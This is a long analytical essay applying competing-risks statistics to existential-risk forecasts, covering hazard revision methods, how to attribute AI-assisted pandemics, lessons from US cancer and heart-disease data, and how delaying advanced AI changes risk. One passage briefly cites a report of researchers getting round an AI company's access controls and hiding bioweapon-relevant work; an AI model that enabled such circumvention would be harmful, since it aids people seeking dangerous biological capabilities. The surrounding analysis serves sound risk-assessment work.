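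A forecaster can avoid the contradiction by using the model for AI alone and deriving the other hazards' probability from it. *Nonparametric competing risks analysis using Bayesian Additive Regression Trees (BART)* (2018) gives two formulas for doing this, which assume that everyone eventually experiences one of the causes. If AI eventually ends 60% of worlds and other hazards end the remaining 40%, doubling AI's subdistribution hazard raises AI's figure to 84% and lowers the other hazards' to 16%. The total stays at 100%, but a change meant to concern only AI cuts the other hazards' probability by more than half. A forecaster using these formulas would need to check whether that reduction was plausible.

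The error is harder to notice when the total is low, because the sum still looks possible. In the running example, doubling both subdistribution hazards gives 19.0% for AI and 12.9% for the other causes, a total of 31.9%, while doubling both cause-specific hazards gives a total of 30.6%. The sum would not pass 100% until both subdistribution hazards had risen about eightfold. A sum below 100% is therefore weak evidence that someone has revised the causes consistently.

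Austin and colleagues still find the model useful for judging whether a factor makes an outcome more or less likely, and for getting a reasonable probability when only one outcome matters. They prefer cause-specific hazards when a decision depends on every cause. Their example is allocating implantable heart defibrillators. Because supply is limited, doctors also need to know how likely a patient is to die of something else. A funder dividing a budget between AI and pandemics needs the probability of every outcome for a similar reason.

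### Low and high totals

The size of the total mainly determines how much the choice of method matters. The table gives AI's new probability for three revisions. The first starts from the panel's 10% total for 2100, the second is the running example, and the third starts from a total of 50%, of which AI accounts for 30 points, and raises it to 80%. The columns for the two hazard methods show the result if the evidence concerns only AI and if it concerns only the rival hazards.

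| Change in the total | Rescaling | Cause-specific, AI evidence | Subdistribution, AI evidence | Cause-specific, rival evidence | Subdistribution, rival evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 15% | 7.5% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| 16.7% to 25% | 15.0% | 18.7% | 18.3% | 9.5% | 10.0% |
| 50% to 80% | 48.0% | 66.2% | 60.0% | 20.7% | 30.0% |

The cause-specific columns assume constant hazards. In the subdistribution columns, the cause that the evidence isn't about keeps its old probability, and the other cause is assigned the rest.

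In the first row, the two hazard methods differ by about 0.1 percentage points. The panel's median of 10% under rapid progress fits both, so nobody could tell from the answers which method the experts' reasoning resembled. The experts differ from each other by far more than 0.1 points, so someone with totals in this range can revise AI's probability directly and ignore the reduction factor. Deciding whether the evidence concerns AI matters much more, because that decision moves the answer from 5% to 10%.

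In the third row, the gap is 6 points if the evidence concerns AI and 9 points if it concerns the rivals. The cumulative hazard has to rise from 0.69 to 1.61 for the total to reach 80%. If AI accounts for the whole increase, it ends many worlds that a rival would have ended later, so the rivals' probability falls from 20% to 13.8%. Holding their probability at 20% ignores this fall. If the rivals account for the whole increase, they end so many worlds before AI would have that AI's probability drops by almost a third, even though its own hazard doesn't change.

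While the total is small, a rough formula gives the size of the gap:

gap ≈ F × ΔH / 2

F is the old probability of the cause that the evidence does not concern, and ΔH is the increase in the total cumulative hazard, which is 0.105 in the running example. For evidence about the rivals, F is AI's 10%, so the formula gives a gap of about 0.5 points, which matches the table. The formula divides by two because it assumes that the new hazard is spread evenly, so on average only half of it has accumulated by the time the other cause would have struck.

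In the February 2026 survey of leaders in AI safety and existential risk, about a quarter of the answers put the total risk at 50% or more. Suppose one of those respondents learns that engineered pandemics are far more dangerous than they had thought, raises the total from 50% to 80%, and leaves AI at 30% because the news was not about AI. Keeping AI at 30% implies that, by the end of the period, AI's cause-specific hazard is two and a half times as high as they had believed. If they think that hazard has not changed, their figure for AI should be close to 21%.

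## AI-assisted pandemics: when one hazard feeds another

Engineered pandemics may become more dangerous because AI systems help people make pathogens. If a forecaster raises their estimate of total existential risk for this reason, the increase reflects both AI and pandemics. Suppose a small group releases a pathogen that it could not have made without an AI system's advice. Competing-risks methods assign only one cause to each catastrophe, so the forecaster has to decide whether to count this one under AI or under pathogens.

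### What "caused by AI" means in different forecasts

The main forecasting exercises would not all classify this pandemic the same way. Ord's estimate is for unaligned AI, which seems to exclude a system that did what a terrorist asked. The Metaculus question's title refers to a catastrophe "due to an artificial intelligence failure-mode". An AI that gives an attacker correct advice has not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, although its safeguards have. But the question's resolution criterion requires only that the catastrophe result principally from the deployment of AI.

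The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about catastrophes "directly caused by AI", but its summary of the answers also uses "AI-related", a much broader term. On its dashboard of AI models' forecasts, the institute counts catastrophes in which AI was the "proximate cause", a legal term for a cause close enough to the harm to create liability. It also includes human-caused epidemics among the dashboard's AI-related incidents. An AI-assisted epidemic that killed 100,000 people would therefore count as AI-related, while one that killed a tenth of humanity might not count as an AI catastrophe.

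Some surveys clearly include misuse. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts on AI risks, including the use of dangerous capabilities in weapons. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) summarises one result as a one-in-five chance, within five years, of AI "gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing mass harm that could kill millions". That figure is not comparable with a forecast of AI takeover.

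An even broader definition would cover every catastrophe that different decisions about AI could have prevented. Taken literally, it would include a nuclear war that a well-designed AI would have prevented.

The table shows how much the wording could change AI's share if forecasters have so far kept engineered pandemics out of the AI category. The last column puts all engineered pandemics in that category, which gives an upper limit because some attackers would not use AI. In the running example, engineered pandemics account for about 2.5 of the 6.7 percentage points for rival hazards, assuming all of Ord's other rows shrink by the same factor.

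| Estimate | AI's share without engineered pandemics | AI's share with all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Running example, existential catastrophe | 60% | 75% |
| Metaculus, global catastrophe | 22% | 43% |
| Metaculus, near-extinction | 46% | 55% |
| 2022 superforecasters, global catastrophe | 24% | 43% |
| 2022 superforecasters, extinction | 38% | 39% |

The superforecasters' pathogen figures include natural pandemics, so their last column is slightly too high. The wording matters a great deal for their catastrophe estimates and hardly at all for extinction, which they thought pathogens very unlikely to cause. The tournament's experts also considered pathogens less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause either outcome, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

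Forecasters may also count the same pandemic twice, once in a question about AI and again in one about biotechnology. This could help explain why the Metaculus shares add up to 112%. In the 2022 tournament, double counting would have made the residual look smaller than it was.

### How much AI adds to pandemic risk

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2025) reports forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records. They estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that probability would change if AI reached various capabilities.

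The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The generalists gave similar answers. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

If AI enabled half of non-experts to produce a live virus, the experts' median estimate of the risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Together, the two measures removed about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added.

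The 0.3% baseline already includes some chance that AI reaches the capability in time, so the risk without the capability must be below 0.3%. If the risk with it is 1.5%, AI may multiply the risk by more than five. These figures also imply that the probability of AI reaching the capability in time is at most 20%.

A later survey gives a reason to doubt the factor of five. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about a similar outbreak in 2028. Their definition was slightly broader because it also included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. By then, AI had passed the troubleshooting test. The earlier experts had put the risk at 1.5% if that happened, but the median in the new survey was again 0.3%. The respondents were different people, and some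 may not have known the test result. Still, forecasters may change their estimates less when a condition is met than earlier conditional forecasts suggest.

Parry and colleagues also asked the respondents to predict the results of a randomised trial of AI help in the laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete basic tasks. Of those who had AI models and the internet, 5.2% finished all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant. The median respondent had expected 27% with AI and 12% without it.

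Of the 65 respondents who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. The respondents also estimated the risk if a repeat of the trial in 2026 found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and the median was 0.7%. The original trial tested models from mid-2025, so it is poor evidence about the much more capable models of late 2026, and it did not test whether AI helps trained biologists.

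Individual forecasts varied far more than these medians. In the first round, the middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* finds a similar multiplier using a model of attacks by individuals. If AI gave many more science graduates the necessary skills and helped them plan an attack, the annual probability of an epidemic from such an attack might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The paper estimates that this increase would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

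That is far below a tenth of humanity. AI might multiply the risk of global catastrophe by less than the risk of smaller epidemics if only governments and expert teams could cause a catastrophe and they need less help. AI might multiply the risk of catastrophe by more if it gave them abilities that no human team has. Neither survey measured how much AI multiplies existential risk, so the factor of five in the calculations below is an assumption.

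### Assigning a joint cause

A forecaster could assign every pandemic to its immediate cause, the pathogen. In the running example, AI then stays at 10% and engineered pandemics at 2.5%, however much AI helped the attackers.

Alternatively, the forecaster could assign a pandemic to AI whenever it would not have happened without AI. Epidemiologists estimate the proportion of such cases with the attributable fraction:

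(R₁ − R₀) / R₁

R₁ is the risk with the exposure and R₀ the risk without it. If R₁ is 1.5% and R₀ is 0.3%, the fraction is 80%. The calculation assumes that the exposure caused the whole difference in risk and never prevented a case. A forecast conditional on an AI capability may not satisfy the first assumption, because faster AI progress could also be a sign of faster progress in biology.

Applying the 80% to the running example moves 2.0 of the 2.5 points to AI, which brings AI to 12.0% and its share of the total to 72%. The other 0.5 points remain with pathogens, and the total is still 16.7%.

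If the pandemic specialist uses the same rule, the attributable fractions add up to more than 100%. None of the engineered pandemics would have happened without modern biotechnology, so biotechnology's attributable fraction is 100%. Adding AI's 80% gives 180%. The two fractions overlap because most of these pandemics needed both causes, so preventing either one would have stopped them.

The institute's figures give the same kind of result. In the scenario with a risk of 1.25%, removing the AI capability would cut the risk by 76%, to 0.3%. Introducing the safeguards would cut it by 68%, to 0.4%. Someone could therefore truthfully attribute 76% of the risk to AI and 68% to the lack of safeguards.

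A forecaster who wants the parts to add up can split the joint cases. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, does this by adding the causes in every possible order and averaging how much each one contributes. With v for the risk when only the listed causes are present, AI's part is

½ × [v(AI) − v(neither)] + ½ × [v(AI and biotechnology) − v(biotechnology)]

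AI without biotechnology produces no engineered pandemics, so the first bracket is zero. The second is 2.5 − 0.5, or 2.0 points. AI gets the average, 1.0 point. Biotechnology adds 0.5 points if it comes first and 2.5 if it comes second, so it gets 1.5. The two shares now add up to 2.5 points, and AI's total is 11.0%, or 66% of all existential risk.

AI's share under Shapley's rule depends on which causes the forecaster lists. Suppose AI adds its 2.0 points only where safeguards are missing, and the forecaster lists missing safeguards as a third cause. Those 2.0 points now require all three causes, so each gets a third of them. AI's share falls from 1.0 to 0.67 points, although nothing about the world has changed. Adding reckless governments or poor public health to the list would shrink it further. Equal division is also a choice. Shapley's rule treats two causes alike if neither has any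 effect without the other, even if a court would hold one much more responsible.

### AI capability as a state of the world

A multistate model removes the need to divide each pandemic between AI and other hazards. Medical statisticians use such models for patients who move between conditions before they die. For example, a person may develop diabetes and then face a higher hazard of fatal heart disease. In the model, heart disease is the cause of death and diabetes is a stage on the way to it.

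For pandemics, the simplest version has two states in which humanity survives. In one, AI cannot yet give attackers much help. In the other, it can. The possible moves are:

| From | To | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI gives little help | AI gives substantial help | a |
| AI gives little help | Ended by an engineered pandemic | b |
| AI gives substantial help | Ended by an engineered pandemic | m × b |
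| AI gives substantial help | Ended directly by AI | h |

Other hazards, such as nuclear war, can end the world from either state. The multiplier m is 5 if the risk rises from 0.3% to 1.5%. In the institute's other scenario, using both safeguards lowers m from about 4.2 to 1.3. It would be below 1 if AI helped vaccines and detection more than it helped attackers.

If P(t) is the probability that a world surviving until time t has reached the second state, the average pandemic hazard at that time is

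b × [1 + (m − 1) × P(t)]

Suppose b is 0.3% a year and m is 5. A forecaster who raises P from 20% to 60% raises the average pandemic hazard from 0.54% to 1.02% without learning anything new about biology. The same change triples the average hazard of AI ending the world directly, because only worlds in the second state face that hazard. The two hazards are therefore dependent overall, even if they are independent within each state. The order in which disasters struck could not by itself reveal this dependence.

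The model separates the outcome from the path to it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) takes a related approach, mapping AI catastrophes as multi-step causal pathways. However, the path does not show which pandemics needed AI. With a multiplier of 5, one in five pandemics that strike after AI becomes helpful would have struck at that time anyway.

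### What a higher total means for AI

When a forecaster raises the total, the effect on AI's figure now depends on which rate the evidence concerns and how the forecaster classifies joint causes. The table compares four reasons for raising the running example's total from 16.7% to 25%. It assumes constant hazards and, for simplicity, that AI can already help attackers at the start of the period.

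| Reason for the higher total | AI's figure by immediate cause | AI's figure with a Shapley split | AI's figure including all pandemics that needed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the revision | 10.0% | 11.0% | 12.0% |
| AI is more likely to end the world directly | 18.7% | 19.6% | 20.6% |
| AI gives attackers more help | 9.5% | 15.0% | 20.6% |
| Engineered pandemics are easier with or without AI | 9.5% | 14.1% | 18.7% |
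| Nuclear war is more dangerous | 9.5% | 10.5% | 11.4% |

The third row shows the largest disagreement. AI has become more dangerous, but its figure falls from 10% to 9.5% when we classify by immediate cause, because a pandemic comes first more often. Under the broad definition, its figure rises from 12.0% to 20.6%. The change in the evidence is extreme, since the multiplier has to rise from 5 to about 24 to bring the total to 25%. A smaller change would still move the figures in the same directions.

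The evidence in the fourth row concerns only biology, but AI's figure still rises under the broad definition because AI multiplies a larger baseline. A forecaster may therefore need to change AI's figure even when the news is not about AI.

The Shapley split gives 15.0% in the third row, the same as proportional rescaling. This is a coincidence, and the two methods give different results in the other rows.

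### Whether to keep the AI category narrow

A narrow AI category covers only catastrophes that AI causes directly, such as a takeover. Its main advantage is that the causes stay separate, so their probabilities add up to the total. It also keeps new forecasts comparable with older ones like Ord's.

A broad category may also come to include almost everything. Some members of the institute's panel already found a catastrophe without AI hard to imagine. Nearly every modern catastrophe would also depend on electricity, but an "electricity" row of 95% would not help anyone decide what to do. The table's broad column would show the same 20.6% whether AI had become more likely to take over or more useful to terrorists. Research on controlling AI systems addresses the first danger, while vaccines and screening orders for genetic material address the second.

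Tabarrok (2026), in *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety*, gives a reason to resist this separation. Tabarrok compares AI's help in a laboratory to repairing a washing machine with a tutor beside you rather than just a manual, and argues that AI risk makes preparing for pandemics more valuable. The essay cites a September 2026 report in which Anthropic described five cases where researchers had used its models for work that might help someone make biological weapons. Some of these users got round access controls and hid sensitive parts of their work. We don't know whether any of them intended to build a weapon or how often such cases go undetected, so the report shows that the route exists, but we can't derive a value for m from it.

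The narrow category also leaves out what AI companies can do to reduce pandemic risk. In the institute's study, stronger protections on AI models were half of a package that cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. The narrow AI row would show no benefit from those protections, and its figure might even rise slightly, because fewer pandemics would strike before an AI catastrophe could.

The narrow category is better for dividing a total, provided that AI-assisted pandemics have their own row. In the running example, the rows would be 10.0% for AI acting directly, 2.0% for engineered pandemics that needed AI, 0.5% for other engineered pandemics and 4.2% for everything else. Readers could then calculate AI's share as 60%, or as 72% if they include the pandemics that needed AI. Forecasters would still have to estimate how many pandemics needed AI, which is harder than estimating how many pandemics there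 will be, but a separate row would at least show that estimate.

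## US deaths from cancer and heart disease: what data cannot show about dependence

AI's share of existential risk does not show how much safer humanity would be without AI. In the running example, AI accounts for 10 of the 16.7 percentage points of total risk. But a pandemic or a war would later have ended some of the worlds that AI ends, so removing AI would cut the total by less than 10 points. The size of the cut depends on how the hazards are linked, which even a complete record of what ended each world would not show. Similarly, medical researchers cannot tell from millions of death certificates how the risks of cancer and heart disease are linked.

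### Progress against cancer

President Nixon declared war on cancer in 1971, and thirty years later many people called it a failure. The age-adjusted US death rate from cancer was 198.7 per 100,000 in 1973, rose to 213 by 1993 and was back at 198.6 in 2000. Over the same period, the death rate from cardiovascular disease, which includes heart disease and stroke, fell sharply. Honoré and Lleras-Muney (2006), in *Bounds in Competing Risks Models and the War on Cancer*, asked whether this decline had hidden progress against cancer.

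Among white men who had reached 45, cardiovascular disease caused 63% of deaths in 1970 and 44% in 2000, while cancer's share rose from 14% to 20%. Heart disease continued to decline after 2000. It caused 41% of all US deaths in 1970 and 24% in 2022, according to *As fewer Americans die from heart attacks, more succumb to chronic heart disease* (Bai, 2025).

People who survive a heart attack can die of cancer later, which raises the number of cancer deaths. This alone does not raise the cancer death rate at a given age, because more people are also alive at that age. But even if cancer has become no more dangerous, the rate rises if the people saved are unusually prone to it. They probably are, since smoking, obesity and heavy drinking increase the risk of both diseases. For example, a smoker might have died of a heart attack at 60 in 1970, while a similar smoker in 2000 might survive the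 heart attack and die of lung cancer at 68.

Trends among younger people fit this explanation. Few of them die of cardiovascular disease, so its decline could not have masked much progress against cancer. Cancer death rates fell by more than half among people under 20 and by 20% among those aged 20 to 44.

### Estimating the trend without assuming independence

Honoré and Lleras-Muney combined death certificates with census counts for 1970, 1980, 1990 and 2000. They studied Black and white American men and women separately, following people over 45 to age 80. For white men alone, they had about 40 million observations in each of 1970 and 2000.

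In their model, each person has two potential times of death, one from cancer and one from cardiovascular disease, and the record shows only the earlier one. They assumed that medical progress multiplied everyone's potential time until death by one factor for cancer and another for cardiovascular disease. They treated all other causes of death as independent of these two, but made no assumption about how the two times were linked. For each pair of factors, they then checked by computer whether any link between the two times could reproduce the recorded deaths. The pairs that passed determine the bounds.

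Honoré and Lleras-Muney's 2004 draft compares the results with those from assuming independence:

| Increase in time until death from cancer, 1970–2000 | Assuming independence | Without assuming independence |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 6% | 13–15% |
| White women | 9% | 20–21% |
| Black men | 0–3% | 7% |
| Black women | 0–3% | 16% |

In every group, the estimated progress at least doubles without the assumption of independence. For lung cancer, dropping the assumption can also reverse the direction of the change. For white women, the estimated time until death from lung cancer fell by about 15% with the assumption but rose by about 13% without it. The figures for Black Americans are less reliable because the census missed more of them and their recorded ages contain more errors.

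The estimates for cardiovascular disease hardly changed, and for white men the increase was about 39% either way. Honoré and Lleras-Muney explain that dependence can distort the estimate for a small risk more than for a large one, because the larger risk removes more of the people who might have died of the smaller one. When we remove AI from the running example, we are estimating the smaller risk, the 6.7% from rival hazards.

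The narrow bounds come from the assumption that progress multiplied everyone's time until death by the same factor. When the researchers dropped this assumption for cardiovascular disease but kept it for cancer, the data were consistent with any change in white men's time until death from cancer between a one-third decrease and a doubling. When they dropped it for both diseases, they could not tell whether cancer survival had improved.

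They also estimated what would happen if one disease disappeared, which is the closest medical parallel to removing AI risk. These figures, from the supplement to the 2006 paper, are for white men who had reached 45:

| | Chance of living past 75 |
|---|---|
| Actual, 1970 | 56.1% |
| Actual, 2000 | 75.6% |
| 2000, without cancer | 78.5–84.8% |
| 2000, without cardiovascular disease | 75.6–91.9% |

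Eliminating the leading cause of death could have raised survival by anywhere from zero to 16 percentage points. Tens of millions of observations could not narrow that range, even when combined with the assumption about progress.

### Why more data would not help

Anastasios Tsiatis proved that the problem is general. The statistician David Cox had noticed it for two causes in 1962, and Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, extended the result to any number. Whatever the true links between causes, there is a model with independent causes that produces exactly the same deaths at the same times. It takes three steps to construct:

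1. At each moment, divide the rate of deaths from each cause by the number of individuals still alive. This gives the cause-specific hazards.
2. Imagine a separate alarm for each cause, which goes off at random at that cause's hazard. The alarms are independent of each other.
3. Let each individual die when the first alarm goes off. At every moment, the same fraction of survivors dies of each cause as in the real record.

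The independent model therefore always fits the data perfectly. Many dependent models fit just as well but imply different net probabilities, meaning the probability of dying from one cause if the others were removed. Tsiatis warns that a good fit "cannot be considered as any kind of confirmation" that the causes are independent.

In an example from Tsiatis, individuals who would survive one of two causes of death for a long time tend to die early of the other. With one choice of numbers, 37% would survive to age 10, in arbitrary units, if only the first cause existed. A researcher with perfect data who assumed the two causes were independent would calculate 14%.

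None of this affects cause-specific hazards or cumulative incidences. Wang and Du (2026), in *Competing Risk Analysis in Cardiovascular Outcome Trials*, explain that a cause-specific hazard depends only on observable events, and that independence matters only when asking what would happen without the competing event. AI's 10% and its 60% share of the total are therefore the same however the risks depend on each other.

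Dependence between hazards can still bias a forecast that changes one hazard and holds the others fixed. If some worlds are vulnerable to every hazard, making AI safer lets more of them survive, which raises the average risk from other hazards among surviving worlds. Recalculating total risk without that increase would overstate the benefit of safer AI. The same selection effect made cancer treatment look worse than it was as heart disease declined.

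Heckman and Honoré (1989) showed in *The identifiability of the competing risks model* that data on patients' characteristics can reveal the net probabilities if those characteristics affect the hazards in certain ways. Honoré and Lleras-Muney point out that the characteristics must vary more widely than they usually do. This method can't be used for human extinction because there is only one case, and therefore no variation.

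### Bounds on the benefit of removing AI

Without any assumption about dependence, the observed probabilities still limit the net ones. The statistician A. V. Peterson published these limits in 1976. Lindqvist (2006), in a review also titled *Competing Risks*, writes them as

F_j ≤ G_j ≤ F

F_j is the cumulative incidence of cause j, G_j is its net probability, and F is the total from all causes. For example, suppose that by age 60, 15% of people have died of cardiovascular disease and 10% of cancer. If cancer were the only cause of death, between 10% and 25% would have died by that age. The figure would be 25% if cancer would also have killed, by 60, everyone who died of cardiovascular disease.

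In 1,000 worlds that match the running example, AI ends 100 within the century, other hazards end 67, and 833 survive. Without AI, the other hazards would still end the 67, and the 833 would still survive. Of the 100 that AI ended, the other hazards might have ended anywhere from none to all before the century was over. Removing AI would therefore leave a risk between 6.7% and 16.7%, which is a reduction of between 10 and 0 percentage points.

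If c is the fraction of AI-ended worlds that a rival would have ended later in the century, the cut is

F_AI × (1 − c)

| Assumption | c | Remaining risk | Cut in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals would have ended none of these worlds | 0% | 6.7% | 10.0 points |
| Independent hazards, constant over time | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.6 points |
| Rivals would have ended half of them | 50% | 11.7% | 5.0 points |
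| Rivals would have ended all of them | 100% | 16.7% | 0 points |

Independence is close to the top of the range, so a forecaster who assumes it can underestimate the benefit of removing AI only slightly but can overestimate it greatly. Lindqvist adapts a result from Bedford and Meilijson showing that independence gives the largest possible reduction in risk if the cause-specific hazards are constant and the hazard from other causes would also be constant without AI. Under those conditions, a forecaster who assumes independence cannot underestimate the benefit.

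The bounds assume that AI does not affect when another hazard would cause a disaster. But removing AI would also prevent the engineered pandemics that depend on it. Under the earlier assumptions, these account for 2.0 percentage points, so removing AI could lower the total risk by as much as 12 points. If AI would instead have prevented some disasters, the total risk without it could exceed 16.7%.

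### Frailty and copulas

A forecaster who wants a single figure instead of a range has to assume a particular form of dependence between the causes. One option is a shared frailty, a number that multiplies every hazard in a given world. A world with a frailty of 2 faces twice the average hazard from AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The causes are independent within each world but dependent across worlds, because an early AI catastrophe is a sign of high frailty.

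Frailty in patients stands for unmeasured differences such as genes or smoking. For humanity, it represents uncertainty about how fragile civilisation is, because the worlds are possibilities that a forecaster cannot rule out. A forecaster who is unsure about this should treat the hazards as dependent, even if events in one area do not affect another.

Statisticians often assume that frailty follows a gamma distribution with an average of 1 and a variance of δ. The probability of surviving every cause is then

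S(t) = [1 + δ × (H₁(t) + … + H_K(t))]^(−1/δ)

H_k is the cumulative hazard of cause k in a world of average frailty. As δ approaches zero, the formula becomes the one for independent causes. To find the benefit of removing AI, a forecaster chooses δ, sets the hazards so that AI still has a 10% probability and the other causes 6.7%, and recalculates the total with AI's hazard at zero.

A copula, which is a more general tool, describes how the dates at which two causes would strike are linked, separately from how likely each cause is. Lindqvist cites a proof by Zheng and Klein that anyone who knows the copula can recover the net probabilities from the observed ones. Kaishev, Dimitrova and Haberman do this in *Modelling the joint distribution of competing risks survival times using copula functions* by solving a system of equations that connects the net and observed probabilities. But the data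 cannot show which copula is right.

The choice of copula can matter as much as the strength of the link. The table below uses two common copulas: the Clayton, which is equivalent to gamma frailty, and the Gumbel, which Wang and Du used for most of their simulations. Strength is measured by Kendall's tau. For two worlds chosen at random, tau is the probability that AI and the rival hazards would both strike earlier in the same world, minus the probability that AI would strike earlier in one world and the rivals earlier in the other. The labels are Wang and Du's.

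| Strength of the link | Kendall's tau | Cut with Clayton | Cut with Gumbel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 9.6 points | 9.6 points |
| Weak | 0.17 | 9.5 points | 8.5 points |
| Moderate | 0.33 | 9.3 points | 7.2 points |
| Strong | 0.50 | 8.9 points | 5.8 points |

The Gumbel copula concentrates the dependence in worlds where both causes would strike early, while the Clayton copula concentrates it in worlds that would survive both for a long time. Only a sixth of worlds end within the century, so the benefit of removing AI depends on the early catastrophes. Knowing only that the hazards are strongly correlated is therefore not enough to determine that benefit.

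Wang and Du found that dependence made little difference in typical heart trials, but that result does not apply to AI. In those trials, competing deaths occur at about 1% a year, compared with 3.5% for the events under study. In the running example, AI's hazard is 1.5 times that of the other hazards. The closest simulation has a competing rate of 5% a year. At that rate and with strong correlation, a treatment that truly multiplied the hazard by 0.80 could appear to multiply it by anything from 0.47 to 1.05, depending on its effect on other deaths.

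### What would put humanity near each end

Poor international coordination could raise every hazard at once without much reducing the benefit of removing AI. Governments that cannot agree on limits for AI might also fail to control pathogens or avoid nuclear war, which is the most obvious reason to expect a small benefit. But if coordination fails in half of possible worlds, and every hazard is five times as high in those worlds as in the rest, removing AI still cuts the total risk by 9.5 percentage points, almost as much as if the hazards were independent. Even in the badly coordinated worlds, the other hazards pose only about a 12% risk over the whole century, so few of the worlds that AI ends would otherwise have ended soon afterwards.

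Removing AI would have a much smaller benefit only if the risk were concentrated in a few worlds that are almost certain to end. If a fifth of worlds carry all of the risk, five-sixths of them end within the century, and removing AI cuts the total risk by 6.4 percentage points. If 17% of worlds carry all of it, 98% of them end, and the cut is 3.2 points. A forecaster would have to believe that humanity is either nearly doomed or perfectly safe, and that the doomed worlds face so many other hazards that removing the largest would save few of them. This seems hard to defend for the hazards Ord describes, since his estimates for AI and engineered pandemics depend on particular technologies and on how well people respond to them.

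A single trigger could also make AI and other hazards substitutes for each other. In a great-power war, for example, a government might deploy a dangerous AI system, or release a pathogen if it had no such system. Suppose wars like this account for one of AI's 10 percentage points of risk, and another hazard would have caused an existential catastrophe in every one of those cases without AI. If the remaining nine points are independent of the other hazards, removing AI cuts the total risk by about 8.7 points. The benefit would be close to zero only if nearly every AI catastrophe had a substitute like this, including those where a system escapes control in peacetime.

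At the other end of the range, the worlds destroyed by AI would be unusually safe from other hazards. Building very advanced AI may take decades of peace, trade and working institutions, which would also help prevent nuclear war and contain pandemics. But a world rich enough to build such AI would probably have advanced biotechnology too. The argument hardly affects the estimate, because going from independence to no overlap adds only 0.4 points.

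A cut of about 8.5 to 9.6 points seems most plausible for the running example. The Gumbel figures show that a smaller cut is possible, but a forecaster who uses one should be able to say which danger would have ended so many of the same worlds within decades.

### When the observed part is also a judgement

Honoré and Lleras-Muney at least knew how many people had died of each disease. Doctors sometimes record the wrong cause of death, but studies comparing death certificates with autopsies suggest that the certificates' accuracy had changed little since the 1960s, except perhaps for the very old. The researchers had to make assumptions only about the deaths each disease would have caused if something else had not killed the person first.

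In an extinction forecast, the 10% and the 6.7% are judgements too, so Peterson's bounds are only as reliable as those figures. Ord's estimate for AI could be off by a factor of three, so the maximum reduction in risk from removing AI could be anywhere from about 3 to 30 percentage points. Plausible forms of dependence produce a much narrower range.

Forecasters can estimate the quantity missing from death certificates by stating the total risk for the century on the assumption that AI cannot cause a catastrophe, either directly or by helping someone else. Suppose a forecaster who otherwise agrees with the running example answers 12%. If removing AI would not change the other hazards, this implies that another hazard would have caused a catastrophe in 53% of the cases where AI causes one, and the forecaster can consider whether they believe that. An answer of 5% falls below Peterson's lower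 limit, which makes sense if the forecaster thinks AI makes some of the other hazards worse. Otherwise, one of the figures must be wrong.

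## Delaying advanced AI: hazards that change with its arrival

Governments and companies could delay advanced AI, whereas removing it altogether is only a thought experiment. A delay would give researchers more time to make AI safe. It would also leave more time for pandemics and wars to occur before advanced AI arrives, and if advanced AI could prevent such disasters, humanity would wait longer for that protection. A forecaster who assigns AI the same hazard every year cannot represent these effects, because that hazard doesn't depend on when advanced AI arrives.

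### State risks and transition risks

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes two kinds of existential risk. A state risk lasts as long as humanity stays in a vulnerable condition. Nuclear war, for example, remains possible as long as countries keep large arsenals. A transition risk, which Bostrom calls a step risk, comes from passing through a change, such as building the first AI that far surpasses human intelligence. Fitch, interviewing Ord, concluded that humanity should deal with state risks as fast as possible but needs to manage transitions sustainably.

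A constant hazard suits a state risk, because waiting twice as long roughly doubles the danger. It misdescribes a transition risk, which does not build up while people wait. Suppose advanced AI arrives T years from now and has a probability p of causing an existential catastrophe when it does. If rival hazards add up to a constant rate b, AI's cumulative incidence is

F_AI = p × exp(−bT)

The second factor is the probability that no rival strikes before AI arrives.

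Estimates of the two kinds of risk should also change differently as time passes. Suppose the first 50 years of the running example pass without a catastrophe. Under a constant hazard, AI's risk over the remaining 50 years is 5.2%. Suppose instead that AI poses a 10% transition risk. Its risk over the remaining 50 years is then still close to 10% if advanced AI first arrives during that time, and close to zero if it has already arrived safely.

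Forecasters don't know when advanced AI will arrive, so they spread its arrival over many possible dates. AI's average hazard then looks smooth, but it still rises and falls with the probability that AI arrives in each year, and forecasters should revise it when they get news about the speed of AI progress.

AI may also pose a state risk after it arrives. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), a paper by Stephen McAleese, describes a future in which hardware is so cheap that anyone can build a superintelligent system on a personal computer. The danger would last as long as people could build such systems.

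### When a delay lowers the total

McAleese asks whether humanity should want superintelligence sooner or later if the aim is to minimise total existential risk. McAleese assumes that an aligned superintelligence, one with beneficial goals, could prevent all later existential catastrophes. Delay therefore exposes humanity to other existential hazards for longer, but it also reduces AI risk by giving alignment research more time to advance.

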